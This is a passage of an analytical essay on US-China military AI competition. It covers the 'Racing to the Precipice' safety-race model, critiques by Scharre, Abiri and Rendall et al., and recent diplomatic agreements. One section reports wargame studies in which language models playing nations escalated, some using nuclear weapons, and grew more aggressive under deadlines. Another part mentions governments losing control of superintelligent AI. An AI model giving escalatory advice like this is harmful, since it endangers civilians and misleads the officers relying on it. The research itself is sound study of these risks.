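Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled the critics' fear mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

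A success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *μ*. When *μ* is large, differences in capability decide most races, so a team gains little by cutting safety.

Suppose two teams with *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1 choose the same safety level *s*, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. Each then has a 50% chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*. Winning is worth *s* more than losing, so the team gains *ε* × *s*. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, so it also loses *ε* × ½. Cutting safety therefore benefits a team whenever *s* is above ½, and both teams keep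 cutting until they reach ½, where the chance of disaster is 50%. For *n* teams, the formula is *s* = *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

Now suppose both teams know each other's capability. Team A has 0.8 and team B has 0.5. Even with no precautions, B can score only 0.5, so A can stay ahead with a safety level of about 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If B had only 0.1, A could stay ahead with a safety level of 0.7, and the chance would be 30%. Two random teams are a third of a point apart on average, so the average chance of disaster is 67%, up from 50% when teams don't know their rival's capability.

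The formulas give these chances of disaster for other cases:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams (*μ* = 1, *e* = 1) | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, half the enmity (*e* = 0.5) | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, skill matters more (*μ* = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Less enmity makes the race safer in every case compared. More information does not always make it more dangerous, since two teams with half the enmity are safer when they know each other's capability than when each knows only its own. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can hinder the trust an agreement needs.

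Advocates of speed can also find support in the model, because a team with a big lead can take the time to be careful. But this applies only if the lead comes from capability, such as better engineers or more chips. A team that gets ahead by skipping tests has already given up the safety that its lead was meant to make possible.

### Where the model fits military AI badly

In the model, safety always lowers a team's score. This assumption is often wrong for weapons, because a crew that knows where its software fails will use it better. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *AI arms race* similarly objected that developers need some safety for their systems to be effective in the real world. The model works better for precautions that reduce combat power, such as waiting for a person to approve each shot during a missile attack.

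Unlike a race, military competition has no single finish line. Militaries field thousands of systems over decades and copy one another's successes, so being first with a targeting program does not end the competition.

In the model, a disaster is equally bad for everyone, but most failures of military AI mainly hurt the side that uses it or the civilians nearby. An army whose air defences shoot down its own jets has good reason to fix them, however close its rival is. The model better describes failures that would harm both countries, such as a software error that starts a nuclear war.

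Finally, the teams choose their safety levels once, without talking to each other, whereas the United States and China can watch each other for years, change course and make agreements.

### Is it an arms race?

Paul Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, argues that "arms race" is the wrong term for military competition in AI. He uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, in which two rivals' military spending grows abnormally fast because of their rivalry. Normal growth is 4% to 5% a year, and in an arms race it exceeds 10%. One estimate put the Pentagon's spending on AI research at $5 billion in 2020, about 0.7% of its budget. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre called the rivalry an "adoption competition", won by the military whose culture best absorbs the technology.

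The spending figures are out of date. The Pentagon requested about $54 billion for its autonomous warfare group for 2027, more than ten times the 2020 estimate. But Congress may not grant the full amount, and the money is for drones as well as AI. Wallace's definition also requires both countries' total military spending to surge, so a jump in one American programme is not enough to meet it.

Scharre's main worry is that the United States and China face a security dilemma, in which each side's attempts to protect itself make the other less safe. In 2016 Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defence, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors built "Terminators" that made faster decisions, "even if they're bad". Each military might hand more decisions to machines to keep up, until neither government could control the pace of a war. High-speed trading programs have similarly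 contributed to sudden crashes in financial markets. Regulators responded with "circuit breakers" that halt trading automatically, but there is no regulator with the power to halt a war.

He also fears a "race to the bottom" on safety, and gives the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors, as an example of what rushed testing can do. Under pressure to stay on schedule, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem. In April 2000 that problem caused a crash that killed 19 people. But the programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, so the case doesn't show that foreign competition makes militaries skip tests.

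Rushing one stage of a weapon's development may not produce the weapon sooner. The F-35 fighter went into production before its first test flight, but took 25 years to go from initial concept to first operational deployment.

Scharre wants the United States to keep competing but to invest in testing, which would make its own weapons better and show other countries that it takes safety seriously. He also wants officials to stop talking about an arms race, because such talk encourages rivals to take shortcuts. Hegseth, however, has described America's adversaries as being in a "wartime arms race", and his cuts to the testing office do little to show other countries that the United States is being cautious.

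### Two newer critiques

Gilad Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, accepts for the sake of argument that countries are racing, and asks whether removing safety rules helps them win. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls the belief that it does the "Regulation Sacrifice". It rests on three assumptions:

- a lead gained through speed will last;
- rules slow innovation down a great deal;
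- moving faster without rules makes a country more secure.

Against the first, he points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. The lead is also short when measured in months. On the second, he argues that clear rules can speed up innovation by reducing uncertainty. Much of the research he draws on concerns environmental regulation, which may be a poor guide to weapons testing. Closer evidence for his view comes from Pentagon auditors, who recommend earlier testing to deliver weapons sooner.

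Abiri's case against the third assumption is mostly about civilian AI. He warns that deregulation will make it easier to produce propaganda, launch cyberattacks and build biological weapons, and that countries will eventually deploy AI they cannot control. These are serious dangers, but a government could regulate commercial models strictly and still rush its drones into service, or do the reverse.

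In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) see three dangers in racing to build AI far more intelligent than people. The United States might lose the race. The race might start a war, since AI is much harder to count than missiles and each side could overestimate its chances. Or both countries could lose control of the AI.

They think China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". China's public statements do not suggest such a race, and neither China nor the United States has shown the secrecy that surrounded the first nuclear weapons. They fear that American talk of a race could provoke a real one. Their claim about China concerns superintelligence, so it is compatible with the PLA's large and open effort to put AI into its forces.

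Rendall and colleagues also answer the best-known argument for racing, which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made in 2024. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to build a healthy lead so that it could later "cash in" part of it to spend time on safety. The race model supports him on this point. But the plan works only if China does not attack before the United States finishes and American leaders slow down once they are ahead. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either condition will hold. The second doubt applies to ordinary weapons too, since the United States already leads in frontier models and Hegseth has used that lead as a reason to speed up.

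### Would China build these weapons anyway?

Advocates of speed can reply that China has its own reasons to build military AI. It wants to be able to win a war over Taiwan, its leaders doubt their officers' judgement, and its factories can make drones cheaply. None of this would change if the Pentagon tested its weapons longer. Scharre himself writes that Russia and China are "undoubtedly" less concerned about ethics and safety than the United States, and that they may not cooperate in good faith.

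The history only partly supports this reply. PLA planners did speed up in response to the Third Offset Strategy. But the Chinese drone that resembles the YFQ-42 appeared so soon after it that Chinese engineers must have started work long before they could see how well the American design performed.

American restraint could have opposite effects on different people in Beijing. Some Chinese specialists fear that their country will fall permanently behind, and a slower United States might make them less desperate. But officers who hope to "overtake on the curve" might see an American pause as their chance.

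But even if China will build these weapons regardless, the United States does not have to skip tests. It can build the same weapons and test them properly, which is what Scharre recommends. China's response matters because it determines how much of the advantage from skipping tests the United States would keep. If China cancels a share *r* of that advantage by hurrying as well, the rule for when to test first becomes:

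(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L* > (1 − *r*) × *V* × *d*

The comparison is still between the loss that testing prevents and the loss that delay causes, but the loss from delay shrinks as China's response cancels more of the benefit of speed. In the wartime version of the invented targeting example, delay would lead to twice as many deaths as testing prevented. Testing first would therefore be better if China's response cancelled more than half of the benefit of speed.

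Nobody has measured *r*. It is probably small for weapons that China is already building as fast as it can, and larger when Chinese officers can point to a new American weapon to get money for one of their own.

### Does China neglect safety?

The White House said in June 2026 that America's competitors use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". Its public memorandum gives no examples. Scharre quotes a similar statement by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, but it was a prediction that Russia and China were "likely" to field systems with less rigorous testing.

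China's official position is that people must stay in control of AI. Xi told Trump in September 2026 that AI should be "always under human control" (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). China's 2021 position paper on military AI had already called for human control of weapons.

In 2018 China told a United Nations meeting on autonomous weapons that it was concerned about systems that combined several features, including attacking indiscriminately and being impossible to stop after launch. Hardly any military would want such a weapon. A drone that chooses its own targets but obeys an order to return would fall outside this definition, so China could oppose "autonomous weapons" and still build it.

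China has also been inconsistent about international declarations. It joined the United States and dozens of other countries in a call for responsible military AI at The Hague in 2023, but did not endorse a more detailed document in Seoul the next year. Neither China nor the United States joined the 35 countries that signed another declaration in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026.

China's binding rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public, so they are weak evidence of how the PLA treats its weapons. The misgivings of Chinese military writers are better evidence that people inside the system take the risks seriously. But they also complain that China lacks good ways to test AI, which suggests that its weapons may be unreliable even if its specialists care about safety.

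The Communist Party's insistence on controlling its army could make it either less or more willing to give AI military authority. Leaders who fear losing control of their forces have a strong reason to limit what machines can do without human approval. But if they distrust their officers even more than the software, they might give the software more authority.

The public evidence does not show whether the PLA tests its AI less thoroughly than the US military does. Outsiders know far more about American testing than about Chinese testing.

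### Language models in simulated crises

Haste could be especially dangerous if commanders on both sides took advice from AI that favoured escalation. Researchers have had language models play countries in a crisis to test whether the models favour escalation.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had eight copies of a model each run an imaginary country. Over 14 turns, the countries could negotiate, trade, arm themselves or attack. All five models they tested tended to escalate, often in ways that were hard to predict, and a few games ended in nuclear strikes.

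*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Lamparth and colleagues, compared the choices of language models with those of 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. Many of the choices were broadly similar, but the models could be more aggressive, and their behaviour depended on details of how the researchers set up the game.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, although all-out nuclear attacks were rare. The models responded to threats by escalating more often than by complying, and none chose to give in. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games with no fixed end but became much more aggressive when it faced a deadline.

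These results do not show that AI would start a war. The models had complete authority, which no government is known to have given them, and they may have treated the crisis as a game to win. Developers have also released stronger models since. The experiments are more relevant to staff officers who ask a model for options under time pressure. If deadlines make a model's advice more aggressive, these officers will get worse advice when they have little time to check it.

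### What the two governments have agreed

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the first such statement by the two countries' leaders, but they gave up little by making it, since neither was known to want a machine to make that decision. It also left a gap, because a president with full control of the launch order could still act on a false warning from software.

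Presidents Trump and Xi went further on general AI risks at the White House in September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments announcing a regular dialogue and a "communication channel" for incidents. The US government called the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese government called it AI.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the United States and China expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

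If a software fault sent an American drone into Chinese airspace, for example, a quick explanation through the channel might keep Beijing from treating it as an attack. But officials have not said publicly who will staff the channel or what happens after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out. Bessent spoke of serious incidents involving each side's models, a description that may not cover a malfunctioning weapon.

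Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen later in November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

How much the agreement would restrict depends on what "involved" means. If a person has to approve every shot, the United States would have to give up the automatic modes that protect its ships from missiles, and the agreement would be stricter than the Pentagon's own directive. If a person only has to switch the weapon on, the agreement would allow almost anything.

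An agreement to require human approval for drone strikes would also be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but a drone that waits for approval may look exactly like one that doesn't, and a software update could turn one into the other. Each government would have to trust the other or find indirect evidence, such as how the other's forces train.

A wider group of countries and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The Next Web reported that six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents. The call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. Google and Meta did not sign. Neither did the United States or China, so the call does not bind either country's military.

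Washington could also make Chinese AI safer without a treaty, by sharing its own safety research. Rendall and colleagues cite a precedent from the Cold War, when the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Sharing this was in America's interest because an unauthorized Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans.

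For most military AI, however, methods that improve safety can also improve combat performance, which makes sharing them riskier. A method that stops software from mistaking an airliner for a bomber could also help the PLA find real bombers. The best methods to share resemble the Cold War devices, which made accidental launches less likely without making missiles more accurate. Examples include ways to recall a drone that has lost its radio link, or to check a warning of attack before responding.
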